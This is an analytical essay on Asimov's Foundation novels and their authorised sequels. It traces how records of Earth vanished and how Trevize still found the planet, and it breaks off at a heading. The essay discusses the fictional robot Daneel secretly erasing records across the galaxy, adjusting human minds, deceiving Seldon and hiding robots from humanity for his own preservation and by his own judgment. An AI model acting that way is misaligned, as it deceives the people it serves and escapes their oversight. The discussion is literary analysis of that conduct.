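*Foundation and Earth* reveals that the Empire gave up trying to restore Earth's soil and moved the remaining population to Alpha, a planet it was already making habitable in Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. Daneel had a part in the move.

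When Asimov changed the cause of Earth's radioactivity, he also made the planned repair unlikely to work. In the 1950 novel, a war had contaminated the surface, so a fresh layer of soil was a sensible cure. From 1985 on, the radiation came from the rock underneath, which would keep giving it off through any soil the Empire laid on top. To a reader who knows about the device, the earlier book's hopeful ending reads as the start of a doomed project.

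Alpha is nearly all ocean. Its people live on a single island about 250 kilometres long and 65 wide, and they call their world New Earth. Trevize hears Earth's history there, but Galactic scholars searching for Earth could not have learned it from the islanders, who hide their existence and secretly plan to kill visitors who might report it.

### How much of the forgetting needed a plot

The planet's condition and people's knowledge of it don't decline together:

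| Novel, in story order | Can people live on Earth? | Do people elsewhere know where it is? | Do they think humanity began there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robots and Empire* | Yes | Yes | Yes, and Settlers revere it |
| *Pebble in the Sky* | In some areas | Yes | Hardly anyone does |
| *Foundation* | The book doesn't say | Dorwin can name its sun and sector | Scholars disagree |
| *Foundation and Earth* | No | No, apart from the islanders on Alpha | It is one legend among many |

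Contempt for Earth's people was enough to stop others believing that the planet was special, even while it still had a governor and a place in the imperial administration. Most of those who would have defended Earth's importance also emigrated. Their children had new home worlds, and after a few hundred generations few families would have kept a story about the old one. Because scholars worked the way Dorwin did, nobody then corrected the mistake.

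Giskard wanted people to stop looking back to Earth, and they did, but he doesn't seem to have ended their habit of looking backward. At the end of the Empire he had hoped for, Hardin complains that people still worship the past, now by rereading old books.

Anyone who later wanted to remove Earth from the record had a fairly easy job, because few people would notice or care. Trevize estimates that people lost interest in Earth about twenty thousand years before his time. That is probably too early, since *Pebble in the Sky* takes place well after that date, but he is right that they lost interest before the records were erased.

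Neglect doesn't explain the last step in how Earth was forgotten as well. Dorwin could still include Sol in his list and say which sector it was in, but about four and a half centuries later, Trevize can't find Earth in the galactic table of planets. Decaying archives lose records more or less at random, so they should have lost records of Earth's neighbours as often as records of Earth. But the documents missing from the Galactic Library are the ones about Earth.

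## How the records of Earth were removed, and by whom

Pelorat has high hopes of the Galactic Library because he thinks an outdated library is the likeliest to have what he needs. In a passage of *Foundation's Edge* (1982) that the blog Promise the Infinite (2016) reproduces, he imagines dusty old librarians telling him that nobody has modernised the place. The Library no longer has anything about Earth, so he loses nothing when Trevize takes him elsewhere.

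### The gap on Trantor

In chapter 1 of *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize tells Dom that known historical works refer to documents about Earth that the Library must once have held. The documents are missing, and no quotations from them survive anywhere else.

Dom isn't surprised that the records are missing, because documents twenty thousand years old decay, or people lose them through carelessness or war. Trevize replies that people make copies, and copies of the copies, so there should be useful material much younger than that. Dom reminds him that raiders sacked Trantor a few centuries ago. Trevize answers that they left the Library alone because the Second Foundation's people protected it, and that those same people recently discovered that the material about Earth was gone. He concludes that someone took it deliberately, "in recent times".

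Trevize's best evidence is the missing quotations. When a book is lost by accident, lines from it usually survive in other people's books. Much of what we have of the earliest Greek philosophers survived this way. If the titles of the documents about Earth survive but no line from them does, someone may have cut the quotations out of other books and left the titles. But the surviving references may come from catalogues and bibliographies, which list titles and don't quote. Trevize calls his sources "known historical records", which could mean either catalogues or books that would normally quote.

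Later in the chapter he goes further and tells Bliss that all references to Earth have gone from the Library. That can't be quite right, because if the titles had gone too, nobody would have known that anything was missing.

His date is also less certain than he suggests. The Second Foundation noticed the gap recently, but the documents could have disappeared at any time since someone last asked for them. Lord Dorwin's reading gives the date some support, since it included archaeologists who still discussed Earth's sun.

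### Could it have been an accident?

An example with invented numbers shows how much Trevize's argument depends on the way the Library stored its documents. Suppose the Library once held twenty documents about Earth and, over the centuries, lost half of its collection at random. Each document would have had a one-in-two chance of disappearing, so the chance of losing all twenty would be one half to the twentieth power, or about one in a million.

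This only works if each document is lost or saved independently of the others. Libraries tend to keep books on one subject together, so a single leak or fire can destroy them all. If the twenty documents shared a shelf and half of the shelves were lost, the chance of losing everything about Earth would be one in two.

The difference matters a great deal to a sceptic. Suppose she begins by thinking there is only one chance in a thousand that anybody removed the documents on purpose. If somebody did, all twenty would certainly be gone. Comparing that certainty with the chance of an accident tells her how far to change her mind:

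| How the Library stored the twenty documents | Chance that an accident destroyed them all | The sceptic's new odds on deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
| In twenty separate places | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 1,050 to 1 in favour |
| In four boxes of five | 1 in 16 | About 62 to 1 against |
| On one shelf | 1 in 2 | About 500 to 1 against |

With numbers like these, if the Library covered a million subjects with twenty documents on each, chance alone would wipe out about one subject completely, and anyone who looked for a gap would find it. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Trevize. Pelorat had been interested in Earth for decades before anyone told him about the gap, so neither of them chose the subject because its records were missing.

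The damaged shelf explains the missing documents but not the missing quotations, which would have been in books on other subjects, on other shelves and on other planets. So a sceptic can accept everything Trevize says about the Library and still ask where he found the surviving titles. If he found them in ordinary history books, an accident is very hard to believe, but if he found them in a catalogue, his case is much weaker.

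People may simply have forgotten Earth. In *Home again, home again, in so many ways*, Wimmer and Wilkins debate whether a whole species could forget its home planet. Wimmer finds this very hard to believe. Wilkins points out that people forgot which part of Earth they came from, and only worked out that it was eastern Africa in the last two hundred years. The comparison is limited, because the first people to leave Africa had no writing and the first people to leave Earth had computers. Wilkins also wonders whether a modern society could lose such knowledge unless a catastrophe threw it back to an earlier stage, and he notes that Asimov's history contains no such catastrophe. Someone may therefore have helped people forget.

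### Gaia's missing years

Trevize finds another gap before he leaves Gaia. He quietly looks for books, films or recordings, finds none, and accuses Bliss of hiding them. She tells him there is nothing to hide, because Gaia has a memory and so has no writing of any kind, not even carvings in stone.

About a billion people share this memory, and Bliss can search all of it much as Trevize would search a computer. Animals, plants, the ocean and rock also hold some of it. Rock stores little in a given space, but there is a great deal of it. Retrieving a fact from rock takes longer, so Gaia uses it for things people rarely want to know. When someone dies, anything valuable in that person's brain passes to other parts of the planet.

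Trevize asks Bliss for the oldest thing she can remember. She goes blank for a moment, because Gaia's very old memories lie deep in its mountains, and then says the oldest is from fifteen thousand years ago. People settled Gaia about three thousand years earlier, before its memory had become planet-wide. Trevize says those first settlers must have kept ordinary records. Bliss hesitates for longer and finds no sign of any.

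Bliss supposes that Gaia's old records were decaying and that people decided they were out of date and not worth saving. When Trevize points out that she is only guessing, she lowers her eyes and says that it must have been so. He thinks a living civilization would be more likely to treat its earliest records with exaggerated reverence. The records of Gaia's settlement would also have mentioned Earth, because the settlers came from there or from a planet that Earth's people had recently colonised. He therefore suspects that whoever removed the records of Earth from Trantor did the same on Gaia. Bliss objects that he has no evidence. Trevize answers that his special talent is for reaching the right conclusion without enough evidence, and she falls silent. A reader who doubts that talent has little reason to accept this answer.

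Bliss's explanation overlooks Gaia's ability to store information it doesn't need in its mountains. A planet that has given up writing has little reason to look after old tapes, but it could easily have copied the settlers' records into the rock. The people alive when the shared memory began must also have known something about where their families came from, and that knowledge ought to have entered the memory with them. Gaia did keep a legend, told by Dom in *Foundation's Edge*, that the robots switched themselves off.

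### Two removals, thousands of years apart

Trevize treats the two gaps as the work of one hand with one purpose, but the dates make the single purpose doubtful.

The Empire began about 12,500 years before Trevize's time, and Gaia's memory therefore goes back roughly 2,500 years before the Empire. Earth was still well known in *Pebble in the Sky*, which takes place later, under the Empire, so its position was no secret when Gaia lost its early records. Deleting that position from one planet's files would not have hidden it from the rest of the galaxy.

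So if somebody did remove the records that early, they were probably hiding something else. Asimov doesn't say what, but the robots are the most likely candidate. Gaia exists because of Daneel, and an honest account of its founding would have had to mention him. Trevize doesn't know this when he argues with Bliss, so he connects the loss with Earth, which he is looking for. The records may also have survived much longer, until someone removed the memory of them from the planet's shared mind. In that case the removal could have happened at almost any date.

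The records missing from Trantor really are about Earth, and they were removed recently, if Trevize is right. The two losses could be fifteen thousand years apart, longer than the Empire lasted. Whoever caused both must have lived, or at least existed, throughout that time.

### The suspects

The Second Foundation had the best opportunity to remove the records, since it guarded the Library on Trantor and its members could adjust minds. Trevize tells Bliss that somebody else was responsible, apparently only because the Second Foundation's people found the gap themselves. That is a weak reason, because they could have reported the gap even if they had caused it. A better reason is that the Second Foundation is only about five hundred years old. It might have removed the records on Trantor, but it can't have had anything to do with Gaia's early history.

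*Foundation's Edge* also shows that the Second Foundation did not control its own planet. Stor Gendibal, one of its leaders, examines the mind of Sura Novi, a woman from Trantor's farming people, and finds a change too delicate for any of his colleagues to have made. Someone more skilled than the Library's guards was therefore working among them unnoticed.

Gaia had the means to remove the Library's records of Earth, and its agent, Novi, was on the spot. Gaia denies having touched the Library, and Bliss offers two reasons to believe it. She says that only a separate individual, who is limited and therefore afraid, needs to lie, and that Gaia wants Trevize to have accurate facts because it relies on his judgment. The second reason is a good one. The first is hard to reconcile with the end of *Foundation's Edge*, where Gaia sends Gendibal and Harla Branno, the mayor of Terminus, home, each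 convinced of having won a small victory and neither believing that Gaia exists. But Gaia is missing records of its own, so it looks more like a victim than a culprit. It may also have helped unknowingly, if one of its agents was really working for Daneel, though that is only a guess.

Branno's government is unlikely to have removed the records. She lets Trevize leave Terminus with Pelorat's search for Earth as his cover story, which would be a strange choice if she had been hiding the planet. The First Foundation is also as young as the Second.

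In *Foundation and Earth* the travellers meet several peoples who would rather not discuss Earth. On Comporellon, one of the oldest inhabited planets, people call it "the Oldest" and believe that it became radioactive as a punishment for using robots. Mitza Lizalor, a government minister, is horrified when Trevize mentions it. A taboo on Comporellon could not have removed records of Earth from a library on Trantor, though it could make people neglect their own archives. Even on Comporellon, Vasil Deniador, a historian who belongs to a group of sceptics, knows the story of Earth and the two waves of settlement, but not Earth's location.

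Solaria's people kill visitors to keep their world secret, but they can hardly bear to meet one another, so they are unlikely to have removed Earth's records. Sarton Bander, the Solarian who receives the travellers, claims that the Spacers made Earth radioactive but professes not to know where the planet is. The islanders of Alpha know Earth's history, but they also seem unlikely to have removed the records, since there are only about twenty-five thousand of them and they live by farming and fishing.

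Trevize's remaining suspect is Earth. He tells Dom that when he finds it he will learn what it is hiding, and then corrects himself: "Hiding or being hidden." For most of the novel he seems to expect some power on the planet that doesn't want visitors. Earth turns out to be dead, and the one responsible for removing its records is on the Moon.

### What Daneel admits

In the final chapter, chapter 21, Daneel confesses that robots working for him removed references to Earth from archives across the galaxy. He ordered this to protect his own existence.

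At the same meeting Daneel admits his part in Gaia, Seldon's plan and the move to Alpha. He also steered Trevize into having to choose the galaxy's future, though he says he did not influence the choice itself. His brain, the latest of several, is failing after about six hundred years. He wants to merge it with the brain of Fallom, a Solarian child whom the travellers have brought with them.

The reason Daneel gives for the removal sounds like the Third Law, the lowest of the four, which would be a weak justification for deceiving a galaxy. He presumably has the Zeroth Law in mind as well and thinks, like the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", that he must preserve himself for humanity's sake. His plans for Fallom fit this reading, because he wants a few more centuries to see Galaxia, the galaxy-wide version of Gaia, through to completion. This is an inference, though, and the Third Law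 alone would have given him a reason to hide.

Daneel's stated motive explains why records of Earth in particular had to go. He lives on its Moon, so anyone who found Earth might find him. Removing the records may also have helped to hide the robots, because good records of Earth would have been full of them, and a historian might have asked what became of the most intelligent ones. His motive would explain this too, as well as the erasure on Gaia, where the robots were a more pressing secret than Earth.

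### How robots could have done it

Daneel had several advantages that could have helped him remove the records of Earth, but Asimov doesn't show him using any of them for that purpose. He had about twenty thousand years, and robots that could pass for human and take jobs as clerks or librarians. He could adjust minds, so an archivist who noticed something might lose interest. As the Emperor's Chief of Staff, he could presumably have obtained almost any file on Trantor.

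None of this fully answers the complaint in *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, which asks the reader to imagine clearing every reference to Earth from the cities of twenty-five million worlds. The references would include films, scriptures, magazine articles and trivia games, as well as misfiled or lost books. If one robot needed a year to clean up one world, cleaning them all in twenty thousand years would take 1,250 robots working without a break. That's not impossible for Daneel, but each world would get only one visit, and copies would keep arriving from places the robots hadn't reached yet.

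Daneel probably didn't need to remove every reference to Earth. The travellers hear about it on nearly every inhabited planet they visit, so the robots either failed to remove all the references or never seriously tried. They seem to have removed the documents that an expert would trust or that would show a pilot where to go. The galactic map in Trevize's ship also leaves out Earth's sun. A legend about a radioactive planet does Daneel little harm, because most people who hear it don't believe it and those who do are usually afraid to go there. In Gregory Benford's continuation of the series, written after Asimov's death, Daneel admits that he could not remove every trace of Earth.

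Removing records from a few major archives would have been mostly enough. If scholars everywhere relied on the Galactic Library on Trantor, as Pelorat hoped to, then removing its records of Earth would have mattered more than searching a million provincial schools. The Fictional World of Archives' *The Foundation Novels by Isaac Asimov and Friends* remarks that the robots and humans who rewrite history in this series do it by destroying some records and keeping others. Daneel seems to have done the same, leaving people their stories about Earth but removing the records they could have checked them against.

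### What his reason doesn't explain

Daneel's wish to protect himself explains who removed the records and, roughly, why, but not why he chose such a difficult method. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* suggests that he could have posted Gaians outside the solar system to turn away the few visitors who came. It also suggests that a robot who wanted to hide could have moved somewhere less conspicuous, such as Aurora, which was empty, instead of living next to a landmark and trying to hide the landmark.

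Guards would not have been a perfect answer, because people talk about a solar system that ships mysteriously avoid. Gaia relies on frightening people off, yet Quintesetz, the historian on Sayshell, could still give Trevize its coordinates, though he was reluctant to. The question about Aurora is harder to answer. Perhaps Daneel had built too much under the Moon's surface to leave, or perhaps he was attached to Earth, as the Settlers once were. Asimov may also have wanted the last scene there.

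The timing is also odd. If documents on Trantor put Daneel in danger, they had done so for thousands of years, including the years when he ran the Empire's government from the same planet. It is unclear why he would have waited until people who could read minds controlled the Library. He may have felt safe while he could watch whoever asked for the documents, and less safe after he left Trantor. Or he may have removed them long before Trevize thinks he did, and the Galaxy-wide lack of interest in the subject that had long protected him kept anyone from noticing.

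Daneel also left the titles of the documents behind. If he had removed those too, the Second Foundation would have had no gap to notice, and a forgery that put Earth in the wrong place might have satisfied Pelorat for the rest of his life. Instead, the missing documents convinced Trevize that somebody had something to hide, which was one of his main reasons for setting out. The gap probably wasn't bait, even though Daneel turned out to be glad that Trevize came, because Daneel said he took the documents to protect himself.

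## How Trevize found Earth despite the erasure

The gap in the Galactic Library gave Trevize a reason to look for Earth but no clue to its location, and none of the people he asked knew where it was. He eventually worked out its position from facts about other planets, which Daneel's robots had not erased.

Asimov divides *Foundation and Earth* (1986) into seven parts, one for each stage of the journey:

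| Part | Chapters | What the travellers find | What it adds to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia | 1–2 | A planet with no old records | A second gap |
| Comporellon | 3–7 | A taboo and a sceptical historian | Positions for three possible Spacer worlds |
| Aurora | 8–9 | Ruins, wild dogs and an inscription | Confirmation that the old positions are good |
| Solaria | 10–12 | Recluses who live with robots | Nothing about where Earth is |
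| Melpomenia | 13–15 | A library on an airless planet | Positions for all fifty Spacer worlds |
| Alpha | 16–18 | Descendants of Earth's last inhabitants | An account of what happened to Earth |
| Earth | 19–21 | A dead planet with a very large moon | Daneel |

### A taboo and a ship's log

The search nearly ended on Comporellon. Its security forces seized the travellers when they landed, because the Foundation had asked every world to send back their ship, the *Far Star*. The ship draws its energy from gravity and is far ahead of anything Comporellon can build. Trevize guessed that the government meant to keep it, and he used this to bargain with the minister, Mitza Lizalor. She let him keep the ship partly because the taboo on Earth made a man looking for it a bad omen, and she wanted him off her planet.

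A taboo is also a poor way to keep a secret, because people who refuse to name a planet still have to know which planet they mean. Comporellon's legend is roughly right about Earth's radioactivity and its robots, and wrong only in its idea of a punishment.

In a passage on Goodreads' *Foundation and Earth Quotes* page, a mythologist, a member of Pelorat's profession, explains that legends pick up borrowings and moral lessons, which scholars try to remove to find "a kernel of truth". The punishment is an obvious moral lesson, so a mythologist would cut it and keep the radioactive planet. This method can identify the suspicious parts of a story, but it can't show that the rest is true. A hundred planets may have copied the same mistake, and according to another line from the novel, even universal belief "is not, in itself, evidence".

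None of the legends gives a position. Trevize got his first positions from Vasil Deniador, the sceptical historian, who had three sets of coordinates from an ancient ship's log and thought they might belong to Spacer worlds. To use them, Trevize needed to know the origin, the direction of the axes and the unit of length. He worked these out by checking them against worlds whose positions he knew. He then looked where the first set pointed and found a star that wasn't on the Galactic map.

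The robots could not have prevented this, because a star they removed from every map in the Galaxy would still be in the sky, and anyone who compared the two would notice the difference. They may not have removed the missing star, though, since mapmakers might have dropped a planet that nobody had lived on for thousands of years.

### From three positions to fifty

On Aurora, the first world on the list, weather had destroyed any useful records, but Pelorat found an inscription with the planet's name, which confirmed that the log listed Spacer worlds. On Solaria, the travellers learned nothing about Earth's position and barely escaped alive.

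Melpomenia had lost almost all its air after its people disappeared. As Wimmer and Wilkins point out, this let its records survive much longer. In the Hall of Worlds, Trevize and Pelorat found a plaque with the names and coordinates of all fifty Spacer worlds. Daneel's robots may never have visited the dead planet, or they may have read the plaque and left it because Earth was never a Spacer world and wouldn't be on the list.

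Pelorat realized that the Spacer worlds on the list, as the first wave of settlement, should form a rough sphere with Earth near the middle. Trevize had the ship's computer find the centre.

The computer first had to correct the coordinates for twenty thousand years of stellar motion. Neighbouring stars drift relative to one another at about thirty kilometres per second, or about two light years over that time. These drifts go in all directions, so averaging fifty stars mostly cancels them. But the stars also circle the centre of the Galaxy together at roughly 230 kilometres per second, which carries them about fifteen light years in the same period. If the old coordinates started from a fixed point in the Galaxy, the whole sphere would have moved by that much, and averaging would not remove the error.

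An illustration with an invented radius shows what the plaque was worth. Suppose the Spacer worlds are spread evenly through a ball of radius *R* with Earth at the centre. The average squared distance of a world from the centre is then three fifths of *R*². If one averages the positions of *n* worlds, the squared error shrinks by a factor of *n*, so the typical miss (strictly, the root-mean-square miss) is:

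typical miss = *R* × √(3 / 5*n*)

The table uses a radius of 50 light years. Its last column is based on a density of four stars per thousand cubic light years, which is about right for the Sun's neighbourhood.

**Illustration: looking for Earth by averaging Spacer positions (ball of radius 50 light years)**

| Positions averaged | Typical miss | Stars within that distance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
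| 3 | 22 light years | About 190 |
| 10 | 12 light years | About 30 |
| 50 | 5.5 light years | About 3 |

Deniador's three positions alone would have left Trevize with a couple of hundred candidate stars, and perhaps many more, because the true centre is farther from the estimated centre than the typical error about four times in ten. The plaque reduced the candidates to a handful.

In the novel, the calculation leads to two candidates, a binary system and a single star, which also fits the table. Alpha Centauri is only 4.3 light years from the Sun, less than the typical miss for fifty worlds, so an average of this kind can't reliably tell the two apart.

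Pelorat's assumption is open to doubt. If the Spacers had settled many of their later worlds from Aurora, the sphere would have formed around a point somewhere between Aurora and Earth. Habitable planets may also be unevenly spread. Either problem would have lengthened the list of candidate stars, but Trevize had a fast ship and could have checked a few dozen.

The robots had removed statements about Earth, but its approximate position can also be worked out from the positions of the fifty Spacer planets. Government statisticians face a similar problem when they publish the population of a county and of every town in it but one. Readers can subtract to get the missing number, so the statisticians have to hide the figure for at least one more town. Daneel would have needed to destroy nearly all the Spacer coordinates too. If his robots had removed forty of the fifty, the number of likely stars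 in the illustration would only have risen from about three to about thirty.

The robots would also have needed to find every copy, including the one in an old ship's log that seems unrelated to Earth. A robot looking for references to Earth would have no reason to destroy that log. To destroy everything that could reveal Earth's position, it would have had to go through most of the early history of space travel.

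### Recognising the right star

The centre the computer had calculated lay close to a star that its map called Alpha. Pelorat was excited because he knew the name came from an ancient word for "first". But Alpha is a binary star, and the travellers knew that Earth's sun was single. When Trevize looked at the real sky near Alpha, he saw a bright star that the map didn't show, and he concluded that this was Earth's sun. The omission had made the star easier to notice, since he might have passed over it if the map had listed it under a dull name with no habitable planets.

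Trevize still goes to Alpha first, because he wants to know more before he approaches Earth. At the start of chapter 17, in a passage that Wimmer and Wilkins quote, he explains what kinds of planets the system can have. Its two stars come within about 1.7 billion kilometres of each other, so a planet has a stable orbit only if it stays within about 200 million kilometres of one of them. This rules out gas giants, which form further out. He thinks this doesn't matter, since nobody can live on a gas giant. But the legends say that Earth's system has a gas giant with enormous rings, so they were already enough to rule Alpha out.

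On Alpha an old storyteller told the travellers about Earth's ruin and the move to the island. His account is better evidence than Comporellon's legend because it comes from the descendants of Earth's last people. They live in isolation, so they probably didn't get the story from the same source as Comporellon. In both traditions Earth is radioactive, but only in Comporellon's is this a punishment.

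The story did little to locate Earth, and hearing it almost led to Trevize's death. To keep their secret, the islanders had infected him with a deadly virus through Hiroko, a young woman who slept with him. She warned the travellers, and they escaped by night.

As the *Far Star* approached the unlisted star, the travellers saw a gas giant with huge rings, and then found that the third planet had an enormous satellite. Pelorat's legends had mentioned both. Such details don't help in choosing a direction, but they are very useful for recognising a place if they are rare. The moon is unusually large, at more than a quarter of Earth's width. The ringed giant may also be a rare feature. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, a character explains that a gas giant tends to sweep up the material around it, so a star with a big one often has no other sizable planet.

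Trevize therefore needed the plaque to get near Earth's star and the legends to tell which of the few nearby stars it was.

Another clue was the standard twenty-four-hour day, which robots couldn't have hidden by removing it from archives, because people throughout the Galaxy still used it. According to Wimmer, it doesn't quite match the day on any planet other than Earth. He finds its universal use hard to believe and thinks the practical problems would be overwhelming. Wilkins answers that people probably live by their own planet's day and use the standard one to convert between worlds. He compares the standard day to the foot, a unit whose exact length nobody can really explain.

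If Wilkins is right, a traveller could check a candidate planet by timing its day. Earth's day lengthens by only about two thousandths of a second per century, so after twenty thousand years it would still match the old standard to within half a second.

The third planet was fatally radioactive and had no life on it, and Trevize seemed to have come all this way for nothing.

### Did Daneel let himself be found?

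Fallom, the Solarian child, was trying to find her home with the ship's computer when she drew Trevize's attention to the Moon. The travellers might otherwise have left. Trevize realised that people could be living inside something so large. When they went closer, Bliss sensed a powerful mind that was neither quite human nor quite robotic. Something then guided the ship into a vast underground chamber, where Daneel was waiting.

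Daneel says he helped bring them there because he needs Fallom in order to outlive his failing brain. If he arranged the whole journey, Trevize didn't overcome the erasure, because Daneel let him through.

The stop on Solaria is good evidence for this reading. The Christian Science Monitor's *Asimov's galactic search for the planet Earth*, a review of the novel, raises the question of what help a Solarian could be to Trevize in his search. A Solarian was no help in finding Earth, but the travellers picked up the child Daneel needed on Solaria, which was one of only three worlds in Deniador's log. If the log had listed three of the fifty Spacer worlds at random, the chance of Solaria being among them was 6 per cent. This low figure is less persuasive because Asimov had his own reason to choose Solaria. Both Solaria and Aurora are important in his robot novels, and Wilkins describes the trip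 as a tour of about half of Asimov's earlier work.

Daneel also had the power to stop them. He could presumably have sent Trevize away believing that the Moon was solid rock, just as Gaia had sent Branno and Gendibal home deceived, but he brought the ship in.

The dangers of the route count against the idea that Daneel planned it all. Wild dogs trapped Trevize on Aurora, Bander tried to kill everyone on Solaria, and on Melpomenia a moss began to grow on the seals of the spacesuits. On Alpha the travellers survived because Hiroko took pity on them. Daneel needed Fallom alive and wanted Trevize's judgment about the future of humanity, so he had little reason to risk their lives when a message with Earth's coordinates would have brought Trevize safely. But he would still have needed a way to get a Solarian child, and that may have been worth a risk.

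The clues also did not depend on Daneel. Settlers chose the Spacer worlds thousands of years before the Empire, and a plaque on a planet with almost no air could last without maintenance. There is no sign that Daneel put the plaque there for Trevize to find. Anyone else who read it and corrected for the motion of the stars would have reached the same region of space.

*The Foundation Trilogy Reread* in Amazing Stories doubts that the robots influenced events as much as they claimed. The doubt is fair, since Daneel is the only witness to most of what he says he did, and he has deceived people for twenty thousand years. His account also seems to fit any outcome, because he could say he helped the travellers if they got through safely, or that he judged the risk acceptable if they nearly died. What actually happened to them is therefore little evidence that he is right.

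The evidence fits best if the erasure failed and Daneel then chose to end his concealment. The robots removed records of Earth from archives, but Trevize still found the planet, and there is little sign that he needed Daneel's help to locate it. Earth was empty, though, and to find the robot behind the erasure he had to get inside the Moon, which he managed only because Daneel wanted him there. Someone who reached Earth with the same coordinates five hundred years earlier, when Daneel's brain was sound and he did not need a Solarian child, would probably have seen a radioactive planet and gone home.

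## How later authors explained the concealment

Asimov died in 1992 without continuing the story past Trevize's meeting with Daneel. Three years later his estate and the publisher HarperCollins signed Greg Bear, Gregory Benford and David Brin to write a new trilogy. They set it in Hari Seldon's lifetime, five centuries before Trevize, when Daneel was still secretly managing the Empire.

In their 1996 panel discussion, Bear and colleagues said they had to respect events that had clearly happened in Asimov's books, but did not have to believe everything a character said about those events, since the character might be repeating hearsay or have a reason to lie. Daneel's confession on the Moon is this kind of testimony. The three writers could therefore keep the hidden robots and the missing records and give better reasons for them than Daneel's brief explanation that he was protecting himself.

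### A historian notices the gaps

In Benford's *Foundation's Fear* (1997), Seldon's wife, Dors Venabili, is a historian and a robot whom Daneel has assigned to protect Seldon. The Fictional World of Archives reproduces a conversation in which she tells Daneel that the historical record contains signs that people have reinvented robots before. He agrees and says he "could not expunge every scrap of data." He has disguised those events "and much else". When she begins to object as a historian, he replies that imperial stability is best for humanity.

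Asimov left open why nobody in the Empire's long history built a robot. In this account, somebody did, and Daneel covered it up. Records of that work would have been much younger than those about Earth, so age and neglect are less likely to have destroyed them.

In Benford's *Foundation's Fear*, imperial scholars have an innocent explanation for what is missing, given in an *Encyclopedia Galactica* entry: the wars of humanity's expansion destroyed all earlier records. But scientists on the planet Sark find ancient data cores holding simulations of Voltaire and Joan of Arc, which they hope will settle the question of Earth. The Empire also seems not to have noticed some older inhabitants of the galaxy. According to Publishers Weekly, the simulations discover a computer virus planted by aliens who now exist only as electronic memories.

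Destroying old records of robots can't stop a clever engineer from inventing robots again. Brin therefore worked out what kind of society would rarely produce such an engineer, and Benford put the idea into the opening of his novel. Aristocrats compete for status and believe they are in charge, while an honest, unimaginative civil service modelled on imperial China's does the governing. The system encourages scholars not to have children. It rewards artists and other eccentrics for revealing themselves, so that they can be set apart and kept from having children too. In Asimov's novels, Daneel removes documents and sometimes adjusts a mind, but in Benford's the robots have arranged a whole civilization so that few people will do anything Daneel needs to hide.

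Stability is an odd defence in a series about the Empire's fall. It may justify what Daneel did in the Empire's best centuries, but by Seldon's time he is already helping to plan for its collapse.

### Robots who disagree with Daneel

Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) takes place around Seldon's trial for treason. A freak accident erases the Laws from the brain of Lodovic Trema, a robot who can pass for human. Daneel has him secretly reprogrammed but can't be sure of his loyalty, and other robots begin to question Daneel's strategy.

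Daneel's opponents call themselves Calvinians, after Susan Calvin, and reject the Zeroth Law. On the 1996 panel, Brin described the robots who follow Daneel and Giskard as heretics, because their new Law lets them do whatever they can rationalise as in humanity's long-term interest. In Brin's plan, the Calvinians believe that robots should obey human beings and that people should know the truth about their past.

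The Calvinians still hide. Olson, in *Foundation's Triumph*, a review of the last book in the trilogy, points out that the robots fought wars among themselves and kept them secret, because they all thought it would harm people to learn that robots were living among them. So the two sides agree about concealing the robots and disagree about erasing the past:

| Robots | Laws they follow | Should people know about robots? | Should people know their own past? |
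|---|---|---|---|
| Daneel's followers | All four | No | No |
| Calvinians | The original three | No | Yes, as Brin first described them |
| Lodovic Trema | None; he makes his own moral choices | He decides for himself | He decides for himself |

The Calvinian position is hard to hold. People can't give orders to robots they don't know exist, so a robot who hides mostly avoids the Second Law. It is also difficult to tell people the truth about their past without mentioning the robots. But the Calvinians' reason for silence is close to the one Susan Calvin gave for the Machines' silence, so in that respect they are true to her.

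Dors distrusts Lodovic because he behaves ethically by choice, and his ethics might one day lead him to harm someone. The same worry applies to Daneel. In *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, Bear argues that the Zeroth Law encourages a robot to interpret its circumstances and so requires it to have something like a conscience. If he is right, both robots rely on their own judgment, and the main difference is that Daneel believes a Law requires him to act on his own judgment.

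Bear sees Daneel as a tragic figure who would not welcome this burden. But Daneel doesn't leave his critics free to disagree. In the third novel, his forces capture thirty Calvinians and send them to a repair world to be converted to the Zeroth Law, but Lodovic hijacks the ship on the way.

### Chaos as a reason for ignorance

Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999) begins when Seldon has recorded his last messages for Terminus and has little left to do. He still worries about what he calls chaos worlds, planets that suddenly produce a burst of new science, art and technology and then collapse into violence. His adopted son, Raych, died on one of them. These outbreaks were once rare, but they have become more frequent and severe. As the Empire's First Minister, Seldon suppressed them and passed a law to help his successors do the same.

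Chaos, which was a mathematical obstacle to prediction for Asimov's Seldon, becomes an illness in Brin's *Foundation's Triumph*. Publishers Weekly's 1999 review of the novel describes it as a mental disease that afflicts all humanity. A review on the fan site Asimov Reviews compares the cause to a virus that limits people's ability to make spectacular technical progress.

If progress can set off a deadly epidemic, keeping people ignorant can help contain it. On Sark, experts revived the simulations from the old archive and boasted of the wonders to come, and then their society fell apart. The Empire's Archives Law bans such material. Earth also went through several periods as a chaos world, and one of them produced the humanlike robots. Old records of Earth would therefore show people how to build robots and remind them of a time of rapid change. This explains why Daneel would suppress the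 history of Earth and robots together, and gives him a much more serious reason than his own safety.

Olson considers the disease the weakest part of the trilogy. He couldn't work out how it was supposed to make advanced societies unstable, and he thinks the authors should have left the galaxy's slow progress unexplained.

Even if the disease is real, the robots' response makes its danger hard to judge. If the authorities crush every outbreak, nobody learns whether a society could recover from one or reach something better. On the panel, Brin compared the Empire to a crib that humanity had started to outgrow. He thought some of the rebellious worlds would go mad but that one would eventually break through.

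This possibility matters even if it is remote. Suppose, for illustration, that an outbreak left alone has a one in a thousand chance of ending well. After a thousand outbreaks, the chance that at least one has ended well is about 63 per cent, and after three thousand it is about 95 per cent. An optimist would let some of them run. But one outbreak, on the planet Madder Loss, threatened to spread across the galaxy, and Daneel might reasonably think a few thousand such risks were too many. Deciding whether to let outbreaks run requires knowing how often they spread, and the robots have kept the people at risk from studying this.

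In *Foundation's Triumph*, Horis Antic, an imperial soil inspector, sends Seldon a paper comparing soil types with currents of molecules in space. Seldon finds a 15 per cent correlation between Antic's patterns and the distribution of chaos worlds, and goes to investigate, although Daneel could have told him the explanation. Carey notes in a review of the novel that Daneel deliberately deceived him about facts on which Seldon's Plan depended.

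### The children's encyclopedia and the ancient ships

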